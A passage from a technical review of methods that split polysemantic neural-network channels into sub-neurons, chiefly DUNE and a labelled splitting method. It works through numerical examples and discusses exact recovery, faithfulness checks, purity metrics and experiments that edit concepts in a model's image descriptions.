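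Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend a control that matches the experiment in everything except the factor under study. Researchers could apply the same deletion rule to channels that have one meaning but receive different inputs for two classes. If these channels scored as highly as the polysemantic ones, the score would not be evidence of separate meanings. Hesse and colleagues report no such control. Bağcı and colleagues later split the weights at random to check their own method, but this tests only whether having more units is enough to improve the scores.

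### More than two meanings

The method separates two classes at a time, and all three new channels keep any other meaning the original had. Suppose the invented channel also responded to dogs, through a dog-face detector with a weight of 2 that is inactive on the car and cat photographs. The detector's average contribution is 0 for both classes, so neither test deletes the edge. On a photograph of a dog where the detector's activation is 3 and the other detectors are inactive, the original pre-activation is 6 − 1 = 5, and the car sub-neuron, the cat sub-neuron and the residual each give 5 too. Adding the sub-neurons and subtracting the residual gives the correct total, 5 + 5 − 5 = 5, but both sub-neurons respond to dogs.

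Hesse and colleagues expect that repeating the procedure would handle more meanings, but have not tested this. In the example, splitting the car sub-neuron into car and dog, and the cat sub-neuron into cat and dog, would produce two groups of three channels. With the residual from the first split, there would be seven channels for three meanings, and several of the channels would still respond to dogs.

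The need for class labels is a more basic restriction, because neither the split nor the test for selecting channels separates meanings that share a class. Hesse and colleagues expect the method to work better in later layers, whose channels tend to correspond more closely to whole objects, but they have tried only one layer of one network. They describe the work as a proof of concept and leave the effect of their hand-set thresholds to future research.

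## Building the split into the weights without labels

Like PURE, DUNE (short for "disentangling units with no error") groups a channel's activations by their contribution vectors, so it needs no class labels. Bağcı and colleagues then turn each group into an explicit sub-neuron by dividing the channel's weights and bias among the groups.

### Finding the groups

Bağcı and colleagues run a set of images through the network, record the channel's value at individual positions, and keep the highest values. For each of these, they compute the exact contribution vector and rescale it to length 1. In the running example, the car's vector (6, 2, 0, 0, 1) becomes (0.94, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.16) and the cat's vector (0, 0, 6, 2, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0.94, 0.31, 0.16). HDBSCAN then sorts the vectors into groups and gives each one a membership probability. The researchers summarise each group by a weighted average,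 its representative:

representative = sum of (membership probability × contribution vector), rescaled to length 1

Suppose the car group also contained a second car with the vector (4, 2, 0, 0, 1), which becomes (0.87, 0.44, 0, 0, 0.22) after rescaling. If the first car had a membership probability of 1 and the second 0.5, the representative would be (0.92, 0.35, 0, 0, 0.18), which is closer to the first car's rescaled vector than to the second's. The rest of the example leaves out the second car, so each representative is the rescaled vector of one photograph.

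Dreyer and colleagues use the average of each group to label new photographs, while Bağcı and colleagues use it to decide which sub-neuron gets each weight.

### Dividing the weights and the bias

For each upstream channel, every sub-neuron has a score, which is the absolute value of that channel's entry in the sub-neuron's representative. A group of sub-neurons wins the upstream channel if

ρ × lowest score in the group > highest score outside the group

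The margin ρ is greater than 0 and at most 1. To find the smallest winning group, we can start with the highest-scoring sub-neuron and add the next highest until the condition holds. We then divide the weight equally among the sub-neurons in that group and give none to the others. If no group wins, we divide it equally among all the sub-neurons.

In the example, the car sub-neuron scores 0.94 for the wheel detector and the cat sub-neuron scores 0, so the car sub-neuron gets the whole weight of 2. Both score 0.16 for the shiny-surface detector. Since ρ × 0.16 is never more than 0.16, neither gets the whole weight of 0.5, and it is split equally between them. The car sub-neuron ends up with weights (2, 1, 0, 0, 0.25) and the cat sub-neuron with (0, 0, 2, 1, 0.25).

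Each sub-neuron's share of the bias is the average fraction of the weights it received:

share of bias = average over all upstream channels of (sub-neuron's weight ÷ original weight)

The car sub-neuron's fractions are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The cat sub-neuron's fractions also average 0.5, so each sub-neuron gets a bias of −0.5.

On the car photograph, the car sub-neuron gives 6 + 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 8 and the cat sub-neuron gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. On a photograph with both objects and the same amount of shiny surface, each sub-neuron gives 8, and the original channel gives 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 16. As in the labelled method, the network adds the sub-neurons' values before any nonlinearity.

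### More than two meanings

The same rule works for any number of groups. Suppose the channel also has a weight of 2 from a dog-face detector, and a photograph of a dog activates this detector at 3 and the whisker detector at 2. The contributions are 6 and 2, so the original pre-activation is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. With ρ at 0.5, the division is as follows.

| Upstream channel | Scores (car, cat, dog) | Winners | Car weight | Cat weight | Dog weight |
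|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.94, 0, 0 | Car | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 0.31, 0, 0 | Car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat eye | 0, 0.94, 0 | Cat | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whisker | 0, 0.31, 0.32 | Cat and dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shiny surface | 0.16, 0.16, 0 | Car and cat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Dog face | 0, 0, 0.95 | Dog | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bias | | | −0.42 | −0.33 | −0.25 |

The dog sub-neuron has the highest score for whiskers, 0.32, but it cannot win alone because the cat sub-neuron's score, 0.31, is more than half of that. Both win over the car sub-neuron, which scores 0.

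| Photograph | Car sub-neuron | Cat sub-neuron | Dog sub-neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8.08 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 8 |
| Cat | 0.08 | 7.17 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Dog | −0.42 | 0.67 | 6.75 | 7 |

Each sub-neuron responds mainly to its own subject, with small positive or negative values for the others. Those small values are part of the sum, so if a ReLU set the −0.42 in the last row to zero, the total would be 7.42 instead of 7.

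The small values grow when the meanings share more of their inputs. Suppose a channel has eight sub-neurons, and inputs that all eight share supply half of its response to a photograph. The matching sub-neuron carries the unshared half plus an eighth of the shared half, or about 56% of the response. The other seven carry about 6% each. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that their sub-neurons are dense, meaning that many are active at once, which may make them harder to interpret.

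### Differences from the labelled method

Dividing the shared weights, instead of copying them to both sub-neurons as Hesse and colleagues do, makes the residual channel unnecessary. It also halves the shiny-surface detector's weight in each sub-neuron, from 0.5 to 0.25, so an image optimised for the cat sub-neuron should contain less shiny surface. DUNE needs three new channels for three meanings, whereas repeating the labelled procedure in the previous section's example would take seven.

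DUNE also handles inhibition better than the labelled rule, because its scores ignore the sign of a contribution. In the earlier example of a road detector that lowers the response to cars by 1, the labelled rule left the inhibition in the cat sub-neuron, so the car and cat sub-neurons gave 8 and −1 on the car photograph. DUNE assigns the road detector to the car sub-neuron, and the values become about 6.9 and 0.1. DUNE also cannot drop an input that inhibits both subjects equally, because it assigns every weight to at least one sub-neuron.

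Neither method can separate a meaning it has not found. Suppose none of the collected activations came from dogs. DUNE would assign the dog-face detector to neither the car nor the cat sub-neuron, so each would get half of its weight. On a dog photograph that activates only this detector, at 3, each sub-neuron would output 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, compared with the full 5 in the labelled method. DUNE therefore weakens the unwanted response to dogs but does not remove it.

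### Choosing the margin

When ρ is low, a sub-neuron gets an input's whole weight only if its score is well above the others', so more weights stay shared. When ρ is 1, the highest-scoring sub-neuron gets the whole weight unless there is an exact tie.

Bağcı and colleagues choose ρ separately for each channel. They try values from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, build the sub-neurons for each value, and measure how much more strongly each group activates its own sub-neuron than the others. They keep the value with the largest average difference.

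For example, suppose the shiny-surface detector contributed 3 for cars and 2 for cats, which gives scores of 0.43 and 0.30. With ρ at 0.5, the sub-neurons share the input. The car sub-neuron has a value of 9 on the car photograph and 0.5 on the cat photograph, while the cat sub-neuron has 1 and 8.5, so the correct sub-neuron leads by an average of 8. With ρ at 0.8, the input goes to the car sub-neuron. Its values become 10.4 and 1.4, the cat sub-neuron's become −0.4 and 7.6, and the average lead rises to 8.5. If separation means this average lead, the search selects 0.8 over 0.5. Some of the selectivity therefore comes from a choice made to increase it, as in the labelled method.

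In DINOv2, the chosen values covered the whole range, and 88 of the 673 units that the researchers split had a ρ of 1.00. Using one value for every unit made little difference up to 0.95, but at 1.00 the images that most strongly activated each sub-neuron became much less alike, probably because even a tiny lead, which may be noise, then determines where a whole weight goes. The best single value, 0.20, did slightly better than the automatic search, but the researchers could identify it only after trying every value.

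### Settings that affect the number of sub-neurons

The user does not set the number of sub-neurons directly. It depends strongly on the user's choice of images, number of activations to keep, and minimum group size. For the main experiments, Bağcı and colleagues took two random positions from each of ImageNet's training photographs, or about 2.6 million positions in all. Keeping 400,000 activations per unit keeps about the top 15%, and keeping 60,000 keeps about the top 2%.

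Keeping more activations makes it easier for rare meanings to form a group. With a minimum group size of 1,000, a meaning must account for at least one in 60 activations if the user keeps 60,000, but only one in 400 if the user keeps 400,000.

*ConvNeXt V2* (Woo, Debnath and colleagues, 2023) introduced the only convolutional network on which Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE. The table compares its configuration with several configurations for vision transformers.

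| Network and layer | Activations kept per unit | Minimum group size | Average sub-neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Base, last linear layer of the fourth stage | 500,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 12 | 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |
| DINOv2-B, layer 11 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with class labels, layer 12 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 |

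The same settings can have different effects in different networks. The transformer trained with labels reached 7.5 sub-neurons per unit with a quarter of the activations that DINOv2-B needed to reach 8.

The number of sub-neurons per unit also varies widely around these averages. The illustrated DINOv2 units have at most 8 sub-neurons, so other units must have more for the average to be 8. In two small language models, where the researchers kept 100,000 activations and lowered the minimum group size to 250, the average was between 26 and 28.

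The minimum group size is hard to interpret because it can also affect a second HDBSCAN setting, which controls how readily the algorithm leaves points ungrouped. According to the documentation for hdbscan, the software library that Bağcı and colleagues use, the second setting equals the minimum group size unless the user sets it separately. Raising the minimum therefore removes small groups and also makes the algorithm stricter about which points belong to the large ones. In the documentation's example, which clusters images of handwritten digits, a minimum of 60 left only two clusters and treated many points as noise. Returning the second setting to 15 while keeping the minimum at 60 recovered several of the lost clusters.

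Bağcı and colleagues leave the second setting at its default. When they tried smaller minimum group sizes, one of their purity scores improved and another got worse, so these tests do not show which value is best.

### Construction cost

For one layer of DINOv2-B, with 400,000 activations per unit, the procedure takes 26 to 30 hours on a single A100 GPU. The layer has 768 units, so this is a little over two minutes per unit. The researchers run the procedure only once, to build the sub-neurons. They describe their code as unoptimised because it processes the units one after another, and say that a smaller minimum group size makes it much faster. The units are independent, so several GPUs could also share the work.

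When each unit is split separately, sub-neurons from different units may represent the same concept. Merging these duplicates would make the layer easier to study, but the sub-neurons would then no longer add up exactly to the original units. The GPU version of the clustering is also not perfectly reproducible, so the results can vary slightly between runs on the same data, and a unit may even get a different number of sub-neurons.

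### Larger filters

ConvNeXt V2 suits DUNE's restriction to linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. Each block begins with a 7×7 convolution, which *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) points out is the only operation in the block that filters across positions. A 1×1 convolution then increases the number of channels, and a second 1×1 convolution reduces it. DUNE splits the outputs of this second 1×1 convolution in the network's last block.

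Between the two 1×1 convolutions, the network rescales each channel according to its strength across the whole image relative to the other channels. Each input to the second convolution therefore depends partly on other parts of the image. The contributions are still exact because the rescaling happens before the layer that DUNE splits.

Many other networks use 3×3 or 5×5 convolutions that combine channels and positions at once. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, responds to windows above wheels. To split such a channel, DUNE could in principle keep a separate entry for each kernel position and divide each weight as before. The weights would still add up exactly, but wheels on the left and right of the kernel would fill different entries, which could split one meaning in two.

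Alternatively, researchers could sum the contributions from all positions and divide each upstream channel's whole kernel in the same proportions. This would also preserve the total but ignore how the contributions vary by position.

Neither approach would help much with the 7×7 convolution in ConvNeXt V2. It is depthwise, so each channel takes input from only one upstream channel. Adding up the contributions would leave a single number, so the only differences left to group by would be between kernel positions.

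## Testing whether a split is faithful to the network

A split can be faithful to the original network in three senses: the split network gives the same outputs as the original, the groups reflect how the network computes the channel, and changing one sub-neuron changes only the concept it represents. A split can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so each needs its own evidence. Comparing outputs applies only to explicit sub-neurons, because a virtual split does not change the network.

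### Exact recovery

DUNE's outputs match the original's by construction. The sub-neurons' shares of each weight add up to the original weight. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to the average of these shares, so the parts of the bias also add up to the whole. Adding the sub-neurons therefore gives

sum over upstream channels of (all shares of the weight × activation) + all shares of the bias = original pre-activation

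This holds for any upstream activations, including those from images unlike any that the researchers used to build the split.

Bağcı and colleagues check the result with R², which measures how much of the variation in the original activations a reconstruction reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the mean)

Suppose four activations are 8, 8, 0 and 0, and a method reconstructs them as 7, 8, 1 and 0. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared differences from the mean add up to 64, so R² is about 97%. DUNE's R² on DINOv2-B is 100%. The network classifies 84.29% of ImageNet's evaluation photographs correctly after the split and 84.3% before it. On the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2, R² is again 100% and accuracy stays at 86.74%. Small rounding errors remain because adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the last digits.

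Accuracy alone would be a weak test. Four sparse autoencoders reproduced only 74% to 85% of the variation in the same layer of ConvNeXt V2, yet the network's accuracy with them was between 86.66% and 86.70%. Comparing the full outputs is a stricter test. For the small language model Gemma 3 270M, Bağcı and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and split networks gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The difference rounded to zero for DUNE but not for any of the autoencoders.

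For the labelled method, Hesse and colleagues report no measured comparison of the combined activation with the original.

### Clipping each part with a ReLU

The split recovers the original neuron exactly only if the network adds the sub-neurons' pre-activations before applying a ReLU. In the running example, suppose only the wheel detector is active, so the upstream activations are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The original pre-activation is 2 − 1 = 1. DUNE's car sub-neuron gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and its cat sub-neuron gives −0.5, so their sum is also 1. If a ReLU is applied to each sub-neuron first, the −0.5 becomes 0 and the sum rises to 1.5.

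Clipping can only raise DUNE's total, because it removes only negative values. In the labelled method, clipping can also lower the total, because the network subtracts the residual channel.

| Method and input | Values before clipping | Correct total | Total after clipping each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels, wheel detector only | Car 1.5, cat −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| With labels, car on a road | Car 8, cat −1, residual 0 | 7 | 8 |
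| With labels, car and cat but no shiny surface | Car 7, cat 7, residual −1 | 15 | 14 |

The mistake is easy to make in an ordinary convolutional network, where software often applies a ReLU to every channel of a new layer automatically. Researchers can still clip a sub-neuron's values for display, as long as the later layers receive the unclipped sum.

Hesse and colleagues do not say whether their inserted layer has a ReLU, but they report that the sub-neurons' average activations for the opposite class were −9% and −21% of the original channel's. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so they must have measured these values before any ReLU. Their rule for choosing the margin ρ also takes absolute values, which would be unnecessary if the activations were never negative. Both details are consistent with exact recovery, but they do not prove that the network adds the channels before the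 next ReLU.

### Why exact recovery does not validate a split

Any division of the weights, even a random one, recovers the channel exactly if the shares add up to the original weights. In the running example, a random split might give sub-neuron A the weights for wheels, cat eyes and shiny surfaces, and sub-neuron B the weights for windows and whiskers, with half of the bias going to each.

| Photograph | Car and cat sub-neurons | Random sub-neurons A and B | Total for either split |
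|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 and 0 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 8 |
| Cat | 0 and 8 | 6.5 and 1.5 | 8 |

The random sub-neurons respond identically to the car and the cat, so they don't separate the two. Yet their R² is 100% and the network's accuracy is unchanged. Bağcı and colleagues used random splits as a control in DINOv2 and found that the resulting sub-neurons were much less pure than DUNE's.

Principal component analysis, which re-expresses a layer's activations along new directions, is another example. When Bağcı and colleagues kept as many directions as DINOv2-B's layer has neurons, R² was 100% and accuracy was 84.29%, the same as for DUNE, but the new directions were no purer than the original neurons.

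Some of DUNE's own choices are also conventions that exact recovery cannot test. The bias has no entry in the contribution vectors, so they don't determine how to divide it. If DUNE assigned the whole bias of −1 to the car sub-neuron, the values for the car photograph would be 7.5 and 0.5 instead of 8 and 0, and the total would still be 8.

Research on dividing all of a network's weights into components has the same problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) calls a division faithful if its components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. But many divisions meet this requirement, and not all help to explain the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore also requires each component to be simple and the network to use as few components as possible for any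 one input.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a requirement called mechanistic faithfulness. For any input, the components that matter should be enough to produce the output, whichever of the others are removed. We could test channel splits the same way. On the cat photograph, the split into cat and car sub-neurons passes, because the car sub-neuron gives 0 and removing it changes nothing. In the earlier split into cars, cats and dogs, the cat sub-neuron supplies 7.17 of the total 8, so removing the other two reduces the response by about 10%. The reduction would be 44% in the earlier example of a channel with eight sub-neurons, where inputs common to all eight supply half of the response.

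### Same outputs from a different mechanism

A learned replacement can match a network's outputs and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note, demonstrates this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number it receives. It uses two ReLUs per number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this network, with a penalty for using many features at once. On varied data, it learned nearly the same pairs of ReLUs as the network. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder also learned a feature that detected this input and produced the whole output, because using one feature incurred a smaller penalty than using three. The original network has no such feature, so the two might behave differently on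 unfamiliar inputs.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders replaced a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step circuits. The explanation matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps.

Splitting the weights avoids part of this problem, because the sub-neurons add up to the original channel on every input, familiar or not. The way the split divides the channel may still be wrong. Olah found that the memorised feature disappeared when the transcoder also had to match how strongly each output reacted to a small change in each input. That requirement would not help to choose between exact weight splits, because the summed sub-neurons of any such split, even a random one, react to these changes exactly as the original channel does.

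### What the contributions can show

Contribution vectors provide better evidence about the grouping than exact recovery does. In a linear layer, they account exactly for the pre-activation, so two groups with different vectors activate the channel through different inputs. The vectors do not show what those inputs mean. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a circuit's interpretability depends on its units, which can also be polysemantic.

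For example, suppose the wheel detector also responds to oranges. A photograph of an orange that activates only this detector, with an activation of 3, has the contribution vector (6, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its cosine similarity with the car's vector is 0.94, so a clustering algorithm would probably put the orange with the cars. The car sub-neuron then gives 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 for the orange. The split is still exact, and the orange and the car do share an input, but "car" is the wrong label for the sub-neuron.

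Researchers can test a grouping more directly by switching off the upstream channels assigned to one sub-neuron. In the running example, switching off the wheel and window detectors should remove the original channel's response to cars but not its response to cats. As predicted, the pre-activation falls from 8 to 0 on the car photograph and stays at 8 on the cat photograph.

On the photographs the researchers used to form the groups, though, this result follows mostly from arithmetic, because each drop equals a contribution they have already computed. The test is more informative on new photographs, where the groups might not apply, or when the researchers remove parts of earlier layers, as Hamblin and colleagues did for terriers and metal cylinders.

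### Changing one concept at a time

If each sub-neuron carries one concept, suppressing it should remove that concept and leave the others. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes such a test in language models, after dividing the weights of single neurons into parts. Removing the part responsible for a neuron's response to certain texts almost eliminated that response, while removing a different part left it nearly unchanged.

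They also divided the neurons' outgoing weights into parts that each promote particular words. Removing a part made its words 87% to 90% less frequent. Removing a different part of the same neuron had a smaller side effect, making those words 14% to 24% more frequent, perhaps because the parts compete.

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They used photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled everyday objects, and tried to remove one object from each description. They started with 80 photographs for each of 37 kinds of object. After excluding five cases in which the original description did not mention the object, they had 2,955 pairs of an image and a concept. For each pair, they followed these steps:

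1. Ask the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?"
2. Use activation times gradient to estimate how much each sub-neuron adds to the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This estimate is the sub-neuron's attribution.
3. Select the smallest set of sub-neurons that accounts for a chosen share of the total positive attribution.
4. Set their activations to zero or another chosen value, and ask for a new description.

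A language model judged whether the new description still mentioned the target object. The researchers then counted how many of the other COCO objects in the original description remained. They multiplied the two success rates to measure balance, so that a method couldn't score well just by ruining the description. For example, raising every selected sub-neuron to five times its maximum removed all the target objects from the descriptions, but it also removed all the other objects.

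Zeroing the sub-neurons that carried 80% of the positive attribution removed 54% of the target concepts and kept 67% of the other concepts. Doing the same to the original neurons removed only 15% of the targets and kept 79% of the rest. The table also shows the best balance for DUNE, the original neurons and the three best autoencoders across all the settings that Bağcı and colleagues tried.

| Units changed | Share of positive attribution | New activation | Targets removed | Other concepts kept | Balance |
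|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE sub-neurons (best) | 100% | Zero | 69% | 56% | 38.9 |
| DUNE sub-neurons | 80% | Zero | 54% | 67% | 36.3 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder (best) | 20% | Minus half the maximum | 53% | 60% | 31.9 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder (best) | 20% | Minus the maximum | 47% | 64% | 30.4 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder (best) | 20% | Minus the maximum | 48% | 60% | 28.6 |
| Original neurons (best) | 100% | Minus half the maximum | 55% | 41% | 22.9 |
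| Original neurons | 80% | Zero | 15% | 79% | 12.2 |

The fairest comparisons are between settings that removed about the same share of targets. In settings that removed 53% to 55% of targets, DUNE kept 67% of the other concepts, the matching pursuit autoencoder kept 60% and the original neurons kept 41%. This is good evidence that sub-neurons allow more precise edits than whole neurons.

Setting sub-neurons to zero can lower a score more than setting whole neurons to zero, even when both sets carry 80% of the positive attribution. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, the sum of sub-neurons at 5 and −3, and the gradient is 1. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score for "Yes" by 2, but setting only the positive sub-neuron to zero lowers it by 5. A random split would have the same advantage, because it also makes it possible to remove a neuron's positive parts and keep the negative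 ones. Bağcı and colleagues do not report this experiment with random splits, so part of the improvement over the original neurons might come just from having smaller pieces.

Autoencoders have a different disadvantage. Their reconstruction errors can change the description before any edit. With no edit, the Archetypal autoencoder removed 9% of the targets and lost 20% of the other concepts. For the unedited DUNE split, the figures were about 1% and 3%, almost the same as for the original neurons.

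The researchers also changed sub-neurons in sets, choosing each set separately for each image and question, so the experiment does not show that each sub-neuron carries one concept or that anyone could pick the right one from its label. The count of remaining concepts also leaves out new mistakes. In one example, suppressing "dog" made the model describe a bird. In another, a train became a tractor of the same colours. Suppressing "car" in a rainy street scene removed the car and its windscreen, but also the intersection.

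LLaVA-OneVision processes images with a transformer, and Bağcı and colleagues did not repeat the test on a convolutional network. Hesse and colleagues measured how selectively their sub-neurons respond but did not edit them to see how the network's output changes.

### A checklist for convolutional networks

For a split channel in a convolutional network, five checks would cover most of these weaknesses.

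1. **Numerical equality.** Run the original and split networks on the same images and find the largest difference in the channel's pre-activation at any position. It should be no bigger than a rounding error. This is stricter than R², which can round to 100.00% even if the typical error is 0.7% of the activations' standard deviation. The check would also reveal a misplaced ReLU or an inhibitory edge that the labelled method had deleted from all three channels. Bağcı and colleagues have published R² and accuracy for ConvNeXt V2, but not the largest difference.

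2. **Held-out images.** Build the split with one set of images and test the sub-neurons on another. Exact recovery holds for any image, but the groups may not. Hesse and colleagues did this on ResNet-50, and Bağcı and colleagues on ConvNeXt V2, but Dreyer and colleagues did not.

3. **Removal of the assigned upstream channels.** Switch off the upstream channels assigned to one sub-neuron and measure the original channel's response to each concept on held-out images. As a control, switch off other upstream channels with a similar total contribution. Hamblin and colleagues have published a related test in AlexNet, but none of the three main splitting papers (PURE, DUNE and the labelled method) reports one.

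4. **A random-split control.** Divide the same channel at random into the same number of sub-neurons and repeat every test of purity or editing. Any advantage that remains must come from the way the method divides the weights. Bağcı and colleagues have published this control for purity in DINOv2, a transformer, but not for ConvNeXt V2.

5. **Weak activations.** Test the sub-neurons on images that activate the channel weakly as well as strongly. The arbitrary division of the bias matters more when the rest of the sum is small. Bağcı and colleagues have published a score for ConvNeXt V2 that covers the whole range of activations, based on how well a single concept predicts each sub-neuron's response. In the tests by Hesse and colleagues, the 3% threshold for including a photograph probably excludes most weak responses.

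## Testing whether each sub-neuron has one meaning

A split can reproduce a channel exactly and still leave several meanings in each part. Bağcı and colleagues therefore separately measure purity, or how close a unit comes to having one meaning. They compare the images that activate a unit most strongly, test how well one named concept predicts its activations, and ask vision-language models (which process images and text together) to judge its purity.

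### Comparing the strongest images

The C-Score, short for coherence score, uses the 100 ImageNet evaluation photographs that activate a unit most strongly. In each photograph, the researchers find the position where the unit is most active and record the values of all the original layer's channels there. These values are the photograph's embedding. The C-Score is the average cosine similarity between embeddings, with more weight on stronger activations:

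C-Score = sum of (weight i × weight j × similarity of i and j) ÷ sum of (weight i × weight j)

Both sums run over all pairs of different photographs. Each weight is the unit's activation, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the researchers report the result as a percentage.

For example, suppose all the weights are equal, and two photographs have a similarity of 0.9 if they show the same subject and 0.1 if they don't. A unit with 100 photographs of cats scores 90, and a unit with 50 of cats and 50 of cars scores about 50. But a unit with 95 of cats and 5 of cars still scores 82, so a rare second meaning has little effect on the score.

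A meaning that appears only at lower activations has no effect, because none of its photographs are among the top 100. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives the example of channel 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50, which responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

A channel's lower activations also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each evaluation photograph. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%.

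### Predicting activations from one concept

SIM@1 covers the whole range of activations. Bağcı and colleagues choose one concept for each unit, such as "cat", using one set of images. They then use an image-text matching model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in each image from a different set. SIM@1 is the correlation between these estimates and the unit's activations, averaged over units and multiplied by 100.

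Suppose a channel's activations are 8 for a cat, 8 for a car, 0 for a dog and 0 for a tree. If we label the cat 1 and the others 0, the labels have a correlation of 0.58 with the activations. A sub-neuron that responds only to cats would give 8, 0, 0 and 0, and its correlation with the labels would be 1.

The researchers use different models to choose the concept and to test it, as Oikarinen and Weng recommend. If one model did both, it could make the same mistake about the concept in both steps and give the unit too high a score. Other researchers still use this kind of test, for instance to evaluate written descriptions of neurons in *LINE* (2026).

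SIM@1 can give a low score to a pure unit if its meaning has no convenient name or the testing model fails to recognise it. The scores are also low in absolute terms. DUNE's average on DINOv2-B is 34.1. For a single unit, a correlation of 0.34 would mean that the concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in the unit's activations.

### Asking vision-language models

The third measure uses three vision-language models as judges. Each model sees two grids, one for each of two units found by different methods. Each grid shows the nine images that most strongly activate its unit. The researchers prompt the models to choose the more coherent grid, counting any shared object, part, colour, texture, material or shape as a common theme. The researchers repeat each comparison with the grids swapped, take the majority verdict, and rank the methods by how often their units win.

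The judges can miss anything outside the top nine images, and a rank depends on which methods are compared. The judges also make mistakes about the images. In one published example, one model described a picture as a roof, another as solar thermal tubes and the third as bamboo. They still agreed on which grid was more coherent, perhaps because the other grid plainly showed dogs.

The judges' verdicts can also differ sharply from the other two measures. On DINOv2-B, DUNE's units won 67% of their comparisons and the original neurons won 43%. Semi-NMF, a method that learns a new set of directions for the layer, won 78%, although DUNE scored much higher on both C-Score and SIM@1.

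### Controls on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several other ways of building units from the same layer, with about eight new units per original neuron. The judges' ranks in the table cover the five constructions but not the original neurons.

| Construction | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | – |
| Random split of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
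| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |
| DUNE with k-means instead of HDBSCAN | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Clusters of raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Clusters of raw activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |

The random split, the most important control, leaves the C-Score almost unchanged and raises SIM@1 only slightly, so having more units does not explain DUNE's improvement. The search for the margin ρ does not explain it either, since any fixed value up to 0.95 did about as well. The contribution vectors therefore seem to carry information about meaning, at least in this network.

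The last two rows show a weakness in the C-Score. For these rows, the researchers clustered the layer's activations directly and used the average of each cluster as a direction, much as O'Mahony and colleagues did. A photograph scores highly on such a direction if its activations point the same way. The C-Score compares the activations of the highest-scoring photographs, and those activations are likely to be similar whatever the photographs show. For instance, if each photograph's activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the direction and otherwise vary at random, the activations of two photographs have a similarity of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

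Bağcı and colleagues also attribute these high C-Scores to the shared space. The other measures support this explanation. The k-means version has a lower SIM@1 than DUNE, and the judges ranked it below even the random split.

DUNE may benefit from a weaker form of the same effect, because it groups activations by their inputs from the previous layer, and those inputs also determine the activations that the C-Score compares. A separate check with CLIP avoids this problem. The average similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each unit's 30 strongest examples rose from 59.9 for the original neurons to 68.0 for DUNE. The separation between two clusters of those examples fell from 23.5 to 15.1, which also suggests purer units.

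### Settings that improve one score and worsen another

The choice of clustering settings also depends on the measure. Bağcı and colleagues changed one setting at a time, starting from the configuration with about four sub-neurons per unit.

| Setting | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| Minimum group size of 500 instead of 1,000 | 61.1 | 30.0 |
| Minimum group size of 100 | 58.0 | 35.6 |
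| Loosest setting for leaving points ungrouped | 55.1 | 35.3 |
| Vectors compressed with UMAP before clustering | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Random split | 34.5 | 12.0 |

The researchers tried eight alternatives, including the four shown here. Every one scored worse than the default on C-Score and better on SIM@1, although some of the differences were tiny. Smaller groups also produce more sub-neurons, so some of these comparisons change two things at once.

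All the settings clearly beat the random split on both measures, so the finding that DUNE makes these units purer does not depend on the exact settings. But a researcher who tuned the method using only one measure could easily choose settings that rank poorly on the other.

The two metrics also gave conflicting results for the margin ρ. Raising its fixed value from 0.95 to 1.00 lowered the C-Score from 61.9 to 50.1 but raised SIM@1 slightly, from 26.1 to 26.7.

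### The only convolutional network

The ConvNeXt V2 results are the most relevant to splitting convolutional channels, and they are much less favourable. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE, at about 7.6 sub-neurons per channel, with the original channels and four sparse autoencoders.

| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
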